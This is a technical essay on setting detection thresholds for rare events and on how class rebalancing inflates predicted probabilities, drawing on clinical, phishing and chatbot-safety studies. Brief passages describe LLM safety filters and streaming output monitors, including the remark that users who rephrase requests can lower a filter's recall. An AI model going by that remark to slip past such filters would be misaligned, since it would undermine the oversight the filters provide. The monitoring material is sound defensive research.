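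Reviewer capacity can also set the threshold. The team flags as many of the highest-scoring cases as it can review, and the lowest score reviewed implies how many false alarms a miss is treated as equal to. That ratio follows from staffing rather than a deliberate choice. *Cohort vs case–control design for transformer-based prediction of asthma exacerbations* reports results for several capacities. In its internal validation data, flagging the top 1% of patients had a recall of 4.6% and a precision of 29.5%, and flagging the top 20% had a recall of 44.5% and a precision of 14.2%. These figures imply that about 6.4% of patients had an exacerbation. Going from the top 15% to the top 20% raised recall by 7.5 points, so roughly one in ten of the extra patients had one. A clinic that can review 20% of its patients is therefore acting as if a miss were as bad as nine or ten false alarms, and one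 that can review 5% as if it were as bad as about five.

### How much can a handful of events show?

Any rule that uses recall needs known events, which are scarce. The force-spectroscopy detector caught 12 of 13 events, which is compatible with a true recall anywhere from 64% to 99.8%. This range comes from an exact calculation that is slightly more cautious than the earlier one. A detector with a recall of 64% would catch 12 or more of 13 events only 2.5% of the time, and one with a recall of 99.8% would catch 12 or fewer just as rarely.

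The threshold is just as uncertain. With 13 events, a 90% recall floor allows one miss, so the event with the second-lowest score determines the threshold, and changing one event in the sample could move it a long way. To show with 95% confidence that recall is at least 90%, a detector must catch 29 out of 29 events that weren't used to choose the threshold (0.9 to the power of 29 is 4.7%). For 95% recall, it must catch 59 out of 59. At a prevalence of 0.1%, a random sample needs about 59,000 conversations to include 59 unsafe ones.

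Non-events are plentiful, so the false-positive rate is much easier to control. In Neyman-Pearson classification, the operator sets a maximum false-positive rate, α, and looks for the highest recall within it. If α is 1%, a simple method is to take 2,000 known non-events that were not used in training and set the threshold so that 20 of them score above it. But the true rate will exceed 1% slightly more than half the time, because the sample can contain fewer high-scoring non-events than expected.

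*Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016) gives a formula for that risk. If the threshold is the k-th lowest of n non-event scores, the probability that the true false-positive rate exceeds α is at most

Σ (from j = k to n) of C(n, j) × (1 − α)^j × α^(n − j)

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from n. This is the chance that at least k of the n scores fall in the lowest 1 − α of the distribution. To keep the risk below 5% with 2,000 non-events and an α of 1%, the operator can allow only 12 of them above the threshold instead of 20. At least 299 non-events are necessary, and with exactly 299 the threshold must be the highest score among them.

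This caution lowers recall. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) proposes controlling both kinds of error at once by using two thresholds and leaving the cases between them undecided. The error rates then apply only to the decided cases, and someone has to deal with the rest.

### Conformal thresholds

Conformal prediction controls the false-positive rate by ranking each new score among known non-events. Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, apply it to email filtering, where it works as follows:

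1. Train the scoring model and freeze it.
2. Score n legitimate emails that played no part in training.
3. For each new email, count how many of those n scores are at least as high as its own.
4. Add one to the count and divide by n + 1. The result is the email's conformal p-value.
5. Flag the email if its p-value is at most α.

With 2,000 legitimate emails and an α of 1%, the rule flags a new email if at most 19 of them score at least as high, because 20/2,001 is just under 1%. If the new email is legitimate and comes from the same source as the others, it is equally likely to take any of the 2,001 places in the ranking. Its chance of ranking in the top 20 and being flagged is therefore at most 1%. This holds for any model, even one with badly calibrated scores. The formal condition is exchangeability, which means that reordering the legitimate emails, including the new one, doesn't change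 their joint distribution.

The p-value is not the probability that an email is legitimate. An email with a p-value of 0.01 may be very likely or very unlikely to be phishing, depending on how common phishing is and how phishing emails score. The method also does not guarantee any level of recall.

The 1% limit holds only on average over all the sets of legitimate emails that the operator might have drawn. With 19 emails above the threshold, the true rate exceeds 1% for almost half of those sets, though usually by a small margin. The Neyman-Pearson threshold, with 12 emails above it, exceeds the limit for less than 5% of them. When Bista and colleagues repeatedly drew sets of 100 legitimate emails, the false-positive rate averaged 0.6% with a standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points, so individual draws could exceed the 1% target. With 1,000 emails, the standard deviation fell to 0.2 percentage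 points, and they recommend using at least that many.

### Coarse scores from language models

Bista and colleagues tested the method on 7,991 public emails, about half of them phishing or spam. They compared BERT, a small language model that they trained for the task, with Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, two older general-purpose models that they only asked for a probability of phishing. They aimed for a false-positive rate of 1%. The first pair of results below uses thresholds chosen on a validation set in the ordinary way, and the second uses conformal thresholds.

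| Model | Distinct scores | Recall, ordinary | False positives, ordinary | Recall, conformal | False positives, conformal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1,176 | 99.6% | 0.8% | 99.5% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 | 93.8% | 4.0% | 87.5% | 0.8% |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 88.7% | 1.5% | 56.4% | 0.1% |

The conformal thresholds met the target for all three models. For Claude, the false-positive rate fell by four fifths and recall fell by 6.3 points. By Bayes' rule, these changes would raise precision from 2.3% to 9.9% at a prevalence of 0.1%. GPT-4o lost so much recall that Bista and colleagues would not use it at this target.

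The coarse scores explain most of this. Claude gave only 11 different scores, such as 0.7, 0.8 and 0.85, and GPT-4o gave only 10. Moving the threshold past one of these scores therefore reclassifies every email that received it. For GPT-4o, one such step raises the false-positive rate from 0.1% to 1.5% and recall from 56.4% to 88.7%, and no threshold gives a result in between. An operator with a 1% limit on the false-positive rate must either accept the lower recall or exceed the limit by half. The three-score detector has the same problem, because flagging the emails with its middle score raises the false-positive rate to 1.02%. A 1% limit rules that out, which halves the detector's recall.

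Rescaling the scores doesn't help. Bista and colleagues also tried temperature scaling and isotonic regression, two common ways of recalibrating probabilities. For Claude and GPT-4o, both gave the same results as the ordinary threshold. Both methods keep cases in the same order, and neither can separate emails with the same score.

The comparison probably overstates the conformal method's advantage a little. For both Claude and GPT-4o, the 1% point falls inside a group of emails with tied scores. The ordinary thresholds included the whole group, while the conformal ones left it out. An ordinary threshold that also left out tied groups that exceeded the budget would very likely have given the same result. Bista and colleagues note that a threshold chosen with the test labels would match the conformal one exactly. With BERT, which has few ties, the difference was small, with 58 false positives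 per 10,000 emails instead of 83 at a phishing prevalence of 2%.

Finer scores helped GPT-4o more. When Bista and colleagues let its answers vary at random and averaged three per email, the number of distinct scores rose from 33 to 105. Conformal recall rose from 28.5% for a single random answer to 73.2% for the average, with the false-positive rate steady at 0.5%. Breaking ties at random brought recall to 80.0% at a false-positive rate of 1.1%, but 17% of decisions depended on the random draw. It would be hard to explain to a user why one email went to review and an identical one didn't.

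### Do thresholds hold on new data?

A conformal guarantee applies to new cases that resemble the calibration cases. Bista and colleagues deliberately broke this condition by calibrating on legitimate emails from one collection and testing on another. BERT's false-positive rate on the SpamAssassin collection was 2.1% after calibration on emails from the company Enron, compared with 1.1% after calibration on SpamAssassin's own emails. GPT-4o's rate was 1.7% when it was calibrated on SpamAssassin and tested on Enron, while Claude's stayed below 1% in both directions. In theory, the rate can exceed the target by as much as the total variation distance between the two collections, which is the largest difference between them in the probability of any set of emails. A simple text classifier could tell which collection an email came from 97.7% of the time, so this distance is large and the bound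 offers little assurance here.

Zhou and Zhan (2026), in *CrisisFake*, ran a harder test with detectors of AI-written social-media posts about disasters. They set thresholds on 6,000 texts from 42 disasters and applied them unchanged to 12,000 texts from nine others. Fourteen combinations of detection method and language model had AUCs between 0.40 and 0.52, which is no better than guessing. With thresholds set for a 5% false-positive rate, these combinations wrongly flagged between 1.4% and 5.5% of human posts and caught at most 3.6% of AI-written ones. With thresholds that maximised Youden's index, one detector flagged 0.6% of human posts and another flagged 99.8%. The index is nearly flat when scores carry almost no information, so chance determines where its maximum falls.

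These failures are evidence about the detectors more than about thresholds. A better test of transfer is the one detector that worked to some extent, which Zhou and Zhan made by refitting the final layer of an existing model, OSM-Det, to disaster posts. It had an AUC of 0.82. The threshold set for a 5% false-positive rate produced a rate of only 1.7% on the new disasters, with a recall of 28.1%. A threshold that produced a 5% rate there would have had a recall of 40.0%. The frozen threshold therefore flagged fewer human-written posts than allowed, but it lost about 30% of the achievable recall.

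A threshold can miss its target even on new data from the same source. Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, tested Jev, a model that returns a probability in answer to a developer's question, as a filter for harmful requests to a chatbot. They chose a threshold at which the system refused at most 10% of harmless prompts in one part of their data. On the held-out part, it refused 14% of the 100 harmless prompts. With so few prompts, the true rate could be from about 8% to 22%, so chance may explain the whole difference.

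Recall also depends on which events the classifier receives. At a threshold of 0.5, Jev blocked 517 of 520 openly harmful requests from AdvBench, but only 181 of 200 from XSTest, whose harmful prompts closely resemble harmless ones. A false-positive guarantee does not reveal such a difference. If users rephrase their requests to get past the filter, recall can fall sharply while the false-positive rate stays on target.

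### One threshold for a text that is still being written

Some monitors check a language model's answer repeatedly as the model writes it, and raise an alarm the first time a safety score falls below a threshold. Each check is another chance of a false alarm. A threshold that wrongly stops 1% of safe answers at a single check could stop far more of them over 50 checks.

In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) solve this by counting errors per answer. An answer triggers an alarm if its lowest score is below the threshold, so they calibrate one threshold on the lowest scores of known safe answers. One version uses the same correction as the conformal p-value and limits the false-alarm rate on average. A stricter version keeps the rate within the limit for all but a chosen fraction of calibration sets, as the Neyman-Pearson threshold does.

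They compared both versions with a more complex method, the e-valuator, which models the scores at each step separately and accumulates evidence over time. The tests covered step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems, conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful answers, and single harmful and harmless exchanges. The single threshold kept false alarms within the limit in every test. Overall, it caught a similar share of bad answers to the e-valuator, which did better on the provoked conversations but worse on the single exchanges. The single threshold also raised alarms earlier, about halfway through a wrong mathematical solution, so users would read less harmful text.

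The quality of the scores mattered much more than the choice of method. The monitors caught nearly all harmful conversations with a scoring model trained for the task, but fewer than 80% with Llama Guard, a general-purpose safety classifier. On the mathematics problems, Schirmer and colleagues also replaced the scoring model with the writing model's own word probabilities, which require no extra computation. At a false-alarm limit of 30%, the share of wrong solutions caught fell from over 90% to about 50%. A single threshold also does not account for any tendency of scores to rise or fall as an answer gets longer, and they suggest that calibrating a separate threshold for each step might help.

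## Why does tuning for recall inflate the estimated probability of the event?

Tuning the threshold for recall leaves every score unchanged, so it does not by itself inflate the estimated probability. The overestimate comes from other things people do when they want high recall. They may train the model on data in which events are artificially common, rescale its scores so that the chosen threshold becomes 0.5, or calibrate the scores on a sample that contains too many events. They may also leave the scores alone but assume that each flagged case is probably an event.

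### Training on rebalanced data

At the default threshold of 0.5, a calibrated model of a rare event usually has very low recall. Many people change the training data so that more scores exceed the threshold, instead of lowering the threshold itself. In 2001, Elkan described changing the training data as the most common way to make a standard learning method apply a different threshold. The simplest version is undersampling, which keeps every event in the training data but only a random sample of the non-events.

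Take 10,000 cases that look the same to the model, of which 1% are events. That makes 100 events and 9,900 non-events. If each non-event stays in the training data with probability 1/99, about 100 of them remain, and the model learns that such cases are events half the time. Dal Pozzolo, Caelen and Bontempi (2015), in *When is Undersampling Effective in Unbalanced Classification Tasks?*, derive the general formula from Bayes' rule. If the true probability is p and each non-event stays with probability b, the probability in the undersampled data is

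p_s = p/(p + b(1 − p))

The remaining share, 1 − p_s, is b(1 − p)/(p + b(1 − p)). Dividing p_s by it gives the odds:

p_s/(1 − p_s) = (1/b) × p/(1 − p)

Undersampling therefore multiplies every case's odds of being an event by 1/b, which adds ln(1/b) to the log-odds. This holds as long as a case's chance of being kept depends only on its class. A model that fits the undersampled data perfectly has learned correct probabilities for a population in which events are more common, so its probabilities are too high for the real population.

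To balance the classes completely, b must equal the ratio of events to non-events. At a prevalence of 1% that is 1/99, so all odds rise 99-fold and all log-odds rise by 4.6:

| True probability | True odds | Odds after balancing | Score after balancing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.099 | 9.0% |
| 1% | 0.010 | 1 | 50% |
| 10% | 0.111 | 11 | 91.7% |
| 50% | 1 | 99 | 99.0% |
| 90% | 9 | 891 | 99.9% |

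The relative error is largest for the least likely cases. A case with a 0.1% chance of being an event scores about 9%, which is 90 times too high. At the top of the scale, real differences almost disappear. A case with a 50% chance of being an event scores 99.0%, and one with a 90% chance scores 99.9%.

### Rebalancing as a hidden change of threshold

In this table, a score of 50% corresponds to a true probability of 1%, which is the prevalence. After full balancing, a score of 50% always corresponds to the prevalence, because balancing multiplies the odds by the factor that turns the prevalence into one half. If both models have learned their data perfectly, flagging at 0.5 after balancing selects the same cases as flagging at the prevalence without balancing. As the previous section showed, a threshold at the prevalence maximises Youden's index and, when 1% of cases are events, gives one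 miss the same weight as 99 false alarms. Anyone who balances the data and keeps the default threshold of 0.5 is using that weighting, probably without knowing it.

Elkan's formula for other choices multiplies the number of non-events by t/(1 − t), which makes a threshold of 0.5 act like a threshold of t on correct probabilities. An operator who considers a missed unsafe conversation as bad as 200 unnecessary reviews would keep one non-event in 200, however many events there are. Menon, Narasimhan and colleagues (2013), in *On the Statistical Consistency of Algorithms for Binary Classification under Class Imbalance*, prove that, under mild conditions, thresholding good probability estimates and training with balanced losses both approach the best possible average of recall and specificity as the data grow. Unlike training with balanced losses, moving the threshold keeps the probabilities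 usable.

At the three-score detector's prevalence of 0.1%, balancing would multiply the odds by 999. Its scores of 0.4, 0.04 and 0.0002 would become 0.9985, 0.977 and 0.17. At a threshold of 0.5, the balanced detector would flag the same 1,100 conversations as the original at 0.04. But the flagged conversations would have an average score of 0.98, and the scores of all conversations would add up to an estimated 17,700 unsafe conversations, when there are 100.

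How closely a real model follows the formula depends on how it learns. Elkan points out that a Bayesian classifier models events and non-events separately and then combines them using the prevalence, so rebalancing changes only its estimate of the prevalence. *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data* (King and Zeng, 2001) explains that sampling by outcome shifts the constant in a logistic regression but leaves the other weights correct in large samples, if the model has the right form. *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance correction* (Piccininni, Wechsung and colleagues, 2024) tested logistic and tree-based models in simulations and on data from a large stroke trial. After random resampling, calibration was very poor and ranking was no better than without it.

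Undersampling can still make sense when data are expensive to collect or process, as long as researchers correct the probabilities afterwards. King and Zeng describe a data set of 303,814 pairs of countries, 1,042 of them at war. A researcher who studied every war and only a small sample of the peaceful pairs could save up to 99% of the variable costs of collecting new data. In *Probabilistic forecasts of extreme heatwaves using convolutional neural networks*, Miloshevich, Cozian and colleagues (2023) trained neural networks on 8,000 years of simulated climate. They undersampled the cases without a heatwave and accounted for the sampling rate before treating the networks' outputs as probabilities.

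### Copied events and class weights

Including every event 99 times has the same effect on the odds as keeping one non-event in 99, because only the ratio matters. Class weights can have this effect without any change to the data. Caplin, Martin and Marx (2022), in *Calibrating for Class Weights by Modeling Machine Learning*, study a training loss in which errors on events have weight w and errors on non-events have weight 1 − w. For a case with true probability p and score a, the expected loss is

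−w × p × ln(a) − (1 − w) × (1 − p) × ln(1 − a)

Setting its derivative to zero gives the score with the lowest loss:

a/(1 − a) = w/(1 − w) × p/(1 − p)

When events and non-events have equal weight, the best score is the true probability of the event. When events have weight w = 0.99 and non-events have weight 0.01, the odds implied by the best score are 99 times the true odds. Balancing the classes inflates the odds by the same factor when the event's prevalence is 1%.

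Caplin and colleagues tested this on 112,120 chest X-rays, fewer than 2% of which were labeled "pneumonia". They trained neural networks with w set to 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99, and averaged the scores of 80 networks for each image. Only the scores from equal weights were calibrated. The heavier weights gave scores that were too high, by close to the amount the formula predicts.

Tree ensembles can depart far from it. In *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, Liu (2026) compared several methods on five data sets, using random forests and gradient boosting. The average gap between scores and event frequencies rose from 0.052 to 0.058 with class weights, 0.064 with copied events and 0.186 with undersampling. Liu concludes that the harm comes from altering the data, not merely from reweighting the loss.

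Another possible explanation is that Liu let the trees of the random forest grow until each leaf contained only events or only non-events, so class weights could not change the event frequency within a leaf. Four of the five data sets also had at most 3.2 non-events per event, so balancing them required only a small shift. These results are therefore weak evidence that class weights are harmless in a logistic regression or a neural network.

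### SMOTE and focal loss

The Synthetic Minority Over-sampling Technique (SMOTE) creates new events instead of copying existing ones. It takes a known event, picks one of its five nearest neighbours among the other known events, and places a new point at a random position on the line between them. In *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026) counted 34,416 works that cite the original 2002 paper, half of them from outside computer science.

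If the synthetic points had the same distribution as real events, SMOTE would multiply all odds by a constant, as copying events does. *Do we need rebalancing strategies?* (2024) proves that the two distributions converge as the number of known events grows, and *Theoretical Convergence of SMOTE-Generated Samples* (2026) finds that they converge faster with fewer neighbours. But people who use SMOTE often have few events, so the two distributions may still differ.

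If the training data contain only six events, the five nearest neighbours of each event are all the others. A synthetic point that SMOTE places at random between two independent events has, on average, two thirds of the variance of a real event, so the synthetic points cluster in the middle of the region where events occur. A model trained on them inflates the odds by more than the usual factor in the middle and by less at the edges. An event unlike the known ones therefore gets a lower score than it would if the odds were inflated by the same factor everywhere. Consistent with this, Liu found that the formula that corrects scores after undersampling does not correct them after SMOTE.

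Focal loss changes the scores differently, by multiplying the usual penalty for a case by (1 − a)^γ, where a is the score for the correct class and γ is a setting the developer chooses. Cases the model already gets right then contribute little to the loss, so training concentrates on the difficult ones. *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation* (Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues, 2020) proves that the scores with the lowest focal loss are generally not the true probabilities. With two classes, these scores are always too close to 0.5, unless the true probability is 0, 0.5 or 1.

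For γ = 2, the formula gives scores of about 7%, 15% and 31% when the true probabilities are 0.1%, 1% and 10%. The odds implied by these scores are about 78 times too high when the true probability is 0.1% and four times too high when it is 10%. On the log-odds scale, the true values are about 2.7 times as far from zero as the scores, so the calibration slope is about 2.7 and subtracting a constant would not correct the scores.

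An ideal model trained with focal loss scores every case on the same side of 0.5 as its true probability, so at a threshold of 0.5 it flags the same cases as an ideal model trained with the ordinary loss. Higher recall therefore has to come from better learning, an added class weight or a lower threshold. Real neural networks are often overconfident, and Charoenphakdee and colleagues found that focal loss sometimes improves their calibration because its error in the opposite direction cancels out the overconfidence. But the ordinary loss did better on most of 30 other data sets.

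### Rescaling scores around the threshold

Scores can also rise after training. Suppose a team chooses a threshold of 0.04 for the three-score detector, but its alarm software has a fixed cut-off of 0.5. The team can convert 0.04 to 0.5 by multiplying the odds for every score by 0.96/0.04 = 24. The score of 0.4 becomes 0.94, and 0.0002 becomes 0.005. The same conversations are flagged, so recall and precision don't change, but the expected number of unsafe conversations, calculated by adding up the scores, rises from 100 to about 1,070.

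In general, moving a threshold t to 0.5 in this way multiplies the odds by (1 − t)/t, which grows as t falls. Keeping a fraction t/(1 − t) of the non-events in training would have the same effect. A team that rescales after every adjustment will therefore see its scores rise each time it lowers the threshold to get more recall, and can easily attribute the rise to the lower threshold instead of the rescaling.

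Other ways of rescaling have similar effects. For example, a team could map scores from 0 to 0.04 linearly onto the range 0 to 0.5, and scores from 0.04 to 1 linearly onto the range 0.5 to 1. A score of 0.4 would then become 0.69. The rescaled score can serve as an alarm level, as long as nobody presents it as a probability.

### Reading a flag as a probable event

Correct probability scores don't help a reader who sees only the flag. Labels such as "fraud" or "unsafe" sound like findings, but the system assigns them based on how a case should be handled.

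A reader who takes a flag to mean "more likely than not" assumes odds above 1. This overstates the true odds by a factor of almost 13 or more for the three-score detector at a threshold of 0.04, and by a factor of at least 53 for the finer-grained detector at 95% recall. Lowering the threshold usually makes this error worse because precision falls.

Rebalancing makes the misreading harder to notice. If the software shows the score next to the flag, scores averaging 0.98 make flagged conversations look almost certainly unsafe, although only 7.3% of them are.

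### Calibrating on an unrepresentative sample

Recalibration fits a function that turns a model's scores into probabilities, and it can only match the frequencies in the sample it uses. Events are often overrepresented in samples for rare events, because a small random sample would have hardly any. Suppose a team recalibrates the three-score detector, whose scores are already correct, on 100 unsafe and 100 safe conversations. About 40 of the unsafe conversations and one of the safe ones have a score of 0.04, so recalibration raises 0.04 to about 0.98. This inflates the odds 999-fold, just as balanced training does, yet a reliability diagram drawn from the same sample would show perfect agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies.

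This can happen by accident. Intharah and colleagues estimate from a random sample of 300 applications of SMOTE that 37% resample the whole data set before splitting it into training and test parts. The test part then has the same artificial prevalence as the training part, so inflated scores can look well calibrated. The force-microscope detector described earlier had a milder form of the problem. Events were much more common in its validation curves than in its test curves, and this difference alone inflates the odds about 21-fold.

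The error is no longer a constant shift if events and non-events are drawn from different populations. King and Zeng give the example of comparing liver-cancer patients from a local hospital with a random sample of Americans who don't have the disease. The patients also differ in having sought medical care, found the right specialist and had the right tests, so a model could learn to recognise people who see doctors.

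Many teams have labels only for cases that an earlier system flagged. If those flags depended only on the score, the frequencies among the reviewed cases are correct for the scores they cover. For the three-score detector at a threshold of 0.04, those frequencies would be 40% and 4%, and the other 98,900 conversations would have no labels. A recalibration that applied the lowest observed frequency to all lower scores would give each of these conversations a probability of 4%, for a total of 3,956 unsafe conversations instead of 20.

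Even for scores that were reviewed, the estimated probabilities are wrong if the cases were chosen using information that the score lacks. Suppose users report half of all unsafe conversations and 2% of safe ones. Of the 1,000 conversations with a score of 0.04, they would report 20 of the 40 unsafe ones and about 19 of the 960 safe ones. A team that reviewed only reported conversations would estimate the probability at this score as about 51%, when it is actually 4%.

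*Nonuniform Negative Sampling and Log Odds Correction with Rare Events Data* (Wang, Zhang and Wang, 2021) gives the formula for training data that keep some kinds of non-event more often than others. If non-events with features x are kept with probability π(x), the log-odds for such cases rise by −ln π(x). For example, a team might keep all events, all false alarms that reviewers have already seen, and 1% of the other non-events. A model trained on these data would give correct probabilities for the kinds of case that the old system flagged, but odds 100 times too high for everything else. A true probability of 4% for a case of the flagged kind would still appear as 4%, while a true probability of 0.02% for any other case would appear as about 2%.

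### What inflated scores do to decisions

Raising all odds by the same factor changes decisions based on a stated probability, but not decisions that use only the ranking, such as reviewing the 500 highest-scoring conversations. A score of 0.1 implies odds of 1 to 9, but after the 99-fold inflation the true odds are 1 to 891. An operator who sets the threshold at 0.1 therefore accepts 891 false alarms for one more event at the margin, instead of the intended nine. If each review takes five minutes, finding that event takes about 74 hours instead of 50 minutes.

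The two ratios multiply because the operator has favoured recall twice, once in training and once in the threshold. On the inflated scores, the threshold that matches nine false alarms per event is 0.917. Someone unaware of the inflation would probably think that much too high for a system meant to miss very little. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues warn that if a model overestimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant, doctors may refer patients for specialised surgery too quickly.

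### The opposite bias in small samples

King and Zeng show that logistic regression tends to underestimate the probability of rare events in small samples. Suppose events usually have higher values of some measurement than non-events. A sample with thousands of non-events and a handful of events will probably include non-events near the top of their range, but it will almost always miss the lowest values that events can have. The model therefore sets the boundary between the classes too high.

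For a model with one explanatory variable whose weight they hold at 1, King and Zeng approximate the bias in the constant as

(π̄ − 0.5)/(n × π̄ × (1 − π̄))

where n is the number of cases and π̄ is their average probability. With 1,000 cases and 20 events, this is −0.48/19.6, or about −0.02, which lowers the odds by 2.4%. Balancing the same data adds ln(49), or 3.9, and multiplies the odds by 49. A case with a true probability of 2% would appear as 1.95% because of the small-sample bias and as 50% because of balancing. When events are rare, the formula is close to −1/(2 × number of events), so the bias is about −0.1 with five events and −0.005 with 100.

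Besides the bias in the constant, ordinary predictions ignore the uncertainty in the estimated weights, which usually also makes the probabilities of rare events too low. King and Zeng simulated data sets of 1,000 cases, 2.8% of them events, and compared ordinary estimates with ones that correct both errors. The two differed by at most about 2 percentage points across the values of the explanatory variable. By comparison, balancing such data could move a probability by as much as 71 points, from 14.5% to 85.5%. The average of the ordinary estimates also exactly equals the event rate in the training data, even if the estimates are wrong for particular cases.

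Undersampling doesn't remove the small-sample bias either. When King and Zeng dropped up to 90% of the non-events and corrected the constant for the new prevalence, the remaining bias grew, partly because they fitted the model to fewer cases.

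## How large is the overestimate in experiments, and does rebalancing give anything in return?

When researchers balance the training data of a logistic regression, its scores rise by almost exactly the amount the odds formula predicts. The scores of more flexible models can depart from the formula, and some weaker models rank cases better after rebalancing. Most experiments have found no such gain for strong models, and lowering the threshold raises their recall as well as rebalancing does.

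### Logistic regression

Van den Goorbergh and colleagues simulated 24 scenarios, with 2,500 or 5,000 training cases, 3 to 24 predictors, and events in 1%, 10% or 30% of cases. For each scenario they generated 2,000 training sets. They fitted logistic regressions to each set as it was, and again after balancing it by undersampling, copying events or using SMOTE. They then tested every model on 100,000 new cases at the natural prevalence.

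Without rebalancing, the median calibration intercepts were between −0.05 and 0.03. With it, they were close to the theoretical shift, which is minus the logarithm of the ratio of non-events to events:

| Events | Theoretical shift | Median intercepts after balancing | True probability at a score of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −4.6 | −4.5 or lower | about 1% |
| 10% | −2.2 | −2.1 or lower | about 11% |
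| 30% | −0.85 | −0.7 or lower | about 33% |

The last column uses the mildest median intercept in each row and treats the error as a constant shift.

Rebalancing did not improve the ranking. Models trained on natural data never had a lower median AUC than those trained on balanced data, and undersampling often reduced the AUC, especially with rare events, small training sets and many variables. With 2,500 cases and 1% events, undersampling leaves about 25 events and 25 non-events. A logistic regression with 24 variables can often separate so few cases perfectly, and its weights then grow without limit. In the other scenarios, adding a fitted constant to the log-odds brought the median intercepts to between −0.07 and 0.03. But van den Goorbergh and colleagues point out that rebalancing and then recalibrating is worth the effort only if the ranking improves.

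The same pattern appeared in real data on 3,369 premenopausal women with ovarian tumours, 20% of them malignant. The models used the woman's age, the size of the tumour and the number of small growths inside it. The AUC was 0.79 to 0.80 with every method. The intercept was about 0.06 on natural data and between −1.32 and −1.50 on balanced data, where the theoretical value is −1.44.

At a threshold of 0.5, the model trained on natural data had a recall of 31% and a specificity of 96%. Lowering the threshold to 0.192, the share of malignant tumours in the training data, had about the same effect as balancing the data and keeping 0.5. Recall rose to between 69% and 75%, and specificity fell to between 74% and 78%.

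The two approaches differ when a doctor uses the score as a probability. A doctor who refers women for specialised surgery at a risk of 30% accepts 2.3 unnecessary referrals per cancer at the margin. In a balanced model, a score of 30% corresponds to a risk of about 9%, which means about ten unnecessary referrals per cancer. At thresholds of 30% and above, the balanced models had a negative net benefit.

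### More flexible models

Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2024) extended the simulations to six learning algorithms in *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models*. They generated 2,000 data sets for each of 18 scenarios, with events in 2%, 20% or 50% of cases. Besides the three methods above, they tried a version of SMOTE that afterwards deletes cases whose nearest neighbours mostly belong to the other class.

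These are median results for a 2% event rate, eight variables and 1,797 training cases, about 36 of them events. A support vector machine fits the boundary with the widest gap between the classes. Random forests and XGBoost combine many decision trees.

| Model | AUC, natural data | AUC, undersampling | AUC, SMOTE | Slope, natural data | Slope, undersampling | Slope, SMOTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
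| Logistic regression | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| Support vector machine | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 1.41 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Random forest | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 1.18 | 0.48 |
| XGBoost | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.22 |

The support vector machine gained most from rebalancing. Undersampling raised its AUC from 0.71 to 0.84, but a logistic regression reached 0.84 without rebalancing. The random forest gained less, and every rebalancing method made XGBoost worse at ranking cases.

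Rebalanced models generally overestimated risk, and oversampling also made their scores much too extreme. Carriero and colleagues recalibrated each model by adding a constant that made its scores correct on average in the test data. This removed the average overestimate but could not change the calibration slope, which was still 0.22 for XGBoost trained with SMOTE. At that slope, two patients whose scores imply a 100-fold difference in odds actually differ less than threefold.

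Carriero and colleagues conclude that recalibration cannot always repair the damage, but their evidence comes from a method that fits only a constant. One that also fitted the slope might have repaired much more. Even with the simple method, support vector machines and random forests trained on undersampled data sometimes had slightly better ranking and calibration than those trained on natural data.

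The other two algorithms, RUSBoost and EasyEnsemble, undersample internally. At 20% events, they had intercepts of about −1.3 without any further rebalancing, close to the theoretical −1.39. Such algorithms therefore inflate scores on imbalanced data even if the user doesn't rebalance it.

Carriero and colleagues also predicted death within 90 days for patients in intensive care. They trained the models on 976 patients, 166 of whom died, and tested them on 33,122 others. Every rebalanced model overestimated the risk. Rebalancing worsened the ranking of patients for every algorithm except the support vector machine, and a random forest trained on the natural data ranked patients best.

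### Patient data

Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, tested balancing on ten clinical data sets with 605,842 patients in total. They invited the developers of several published models to retrain them and change only the class mix. Here are the calibration intercepts for four of the models:

| Outcome and model | Events | Theoretical shift | Natural data | Undersampling | Copied events | SMOTE |
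|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary artery disease, logistic regression | 11.1% | −2.08 | 0.05 | −2.12 | −2.08 | −2.05 |
| Self-reported diabetes, neural network | 13.9% | −1.82 | −0.09 | −1.83 | −1.71 | −1.47 |
| Undiagnosed diabetes, XGBoost | 4.0% | −3.18 | −0.20 | −3.42 | −3.27 | −1.81 |
| Death within 48 hours, gradient boosting | 4.6% | −3.03 | −0.05 | −3.16 | −0.91 | −0.36 |

Undersampling produced roughly the theoretical shift in all four models. The other two methods did the same in the logistic regression, but oversampling had a much smaller effect on the gradient boosting model. A likely reason is that flexible trees can isolate the copied or synthetic events in small regions of the data. Scores then rise steeply near known events and much less elsewhere, which limits the average overestimate but makes the scores too extreme. The calibration slope of the gradient boosting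 model fell from 0.87 to 0.66 with copied events, and oversampling lowered the slope of XGBoost even more in the simulations by Carriero and colleagues.

One model predicted whether patients with sepsis would survive, and 92.6% did. Because survival was the common outcome, balancing made the scores too low, with an intercept of about 2.5, as the formula predicts. So balancing overstates the probability of whichever outcome is less common.

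Across all ten data sets, the median Brier score worsened by 0.029 to 0.080, depending on the method. The AUC fell by a median of 0.002 with copied events and 0.01 with SMOTE, and did not change significantly with undersampling.

Undersampling clearly improved the AUC in one case, from 0.88 to 0.91, for a random forest that predicts low blood sugar in intensive care from 3.7 million measurements. But the area under the precision-recall curve fell from 0.22 to 0.19, and the Brier score worsened from 0.016 to 0.118. This suggests that undersampling made the ranking worse among the highest-scored cases and better further down. Such a model might still suit an operator who needs very high recall.

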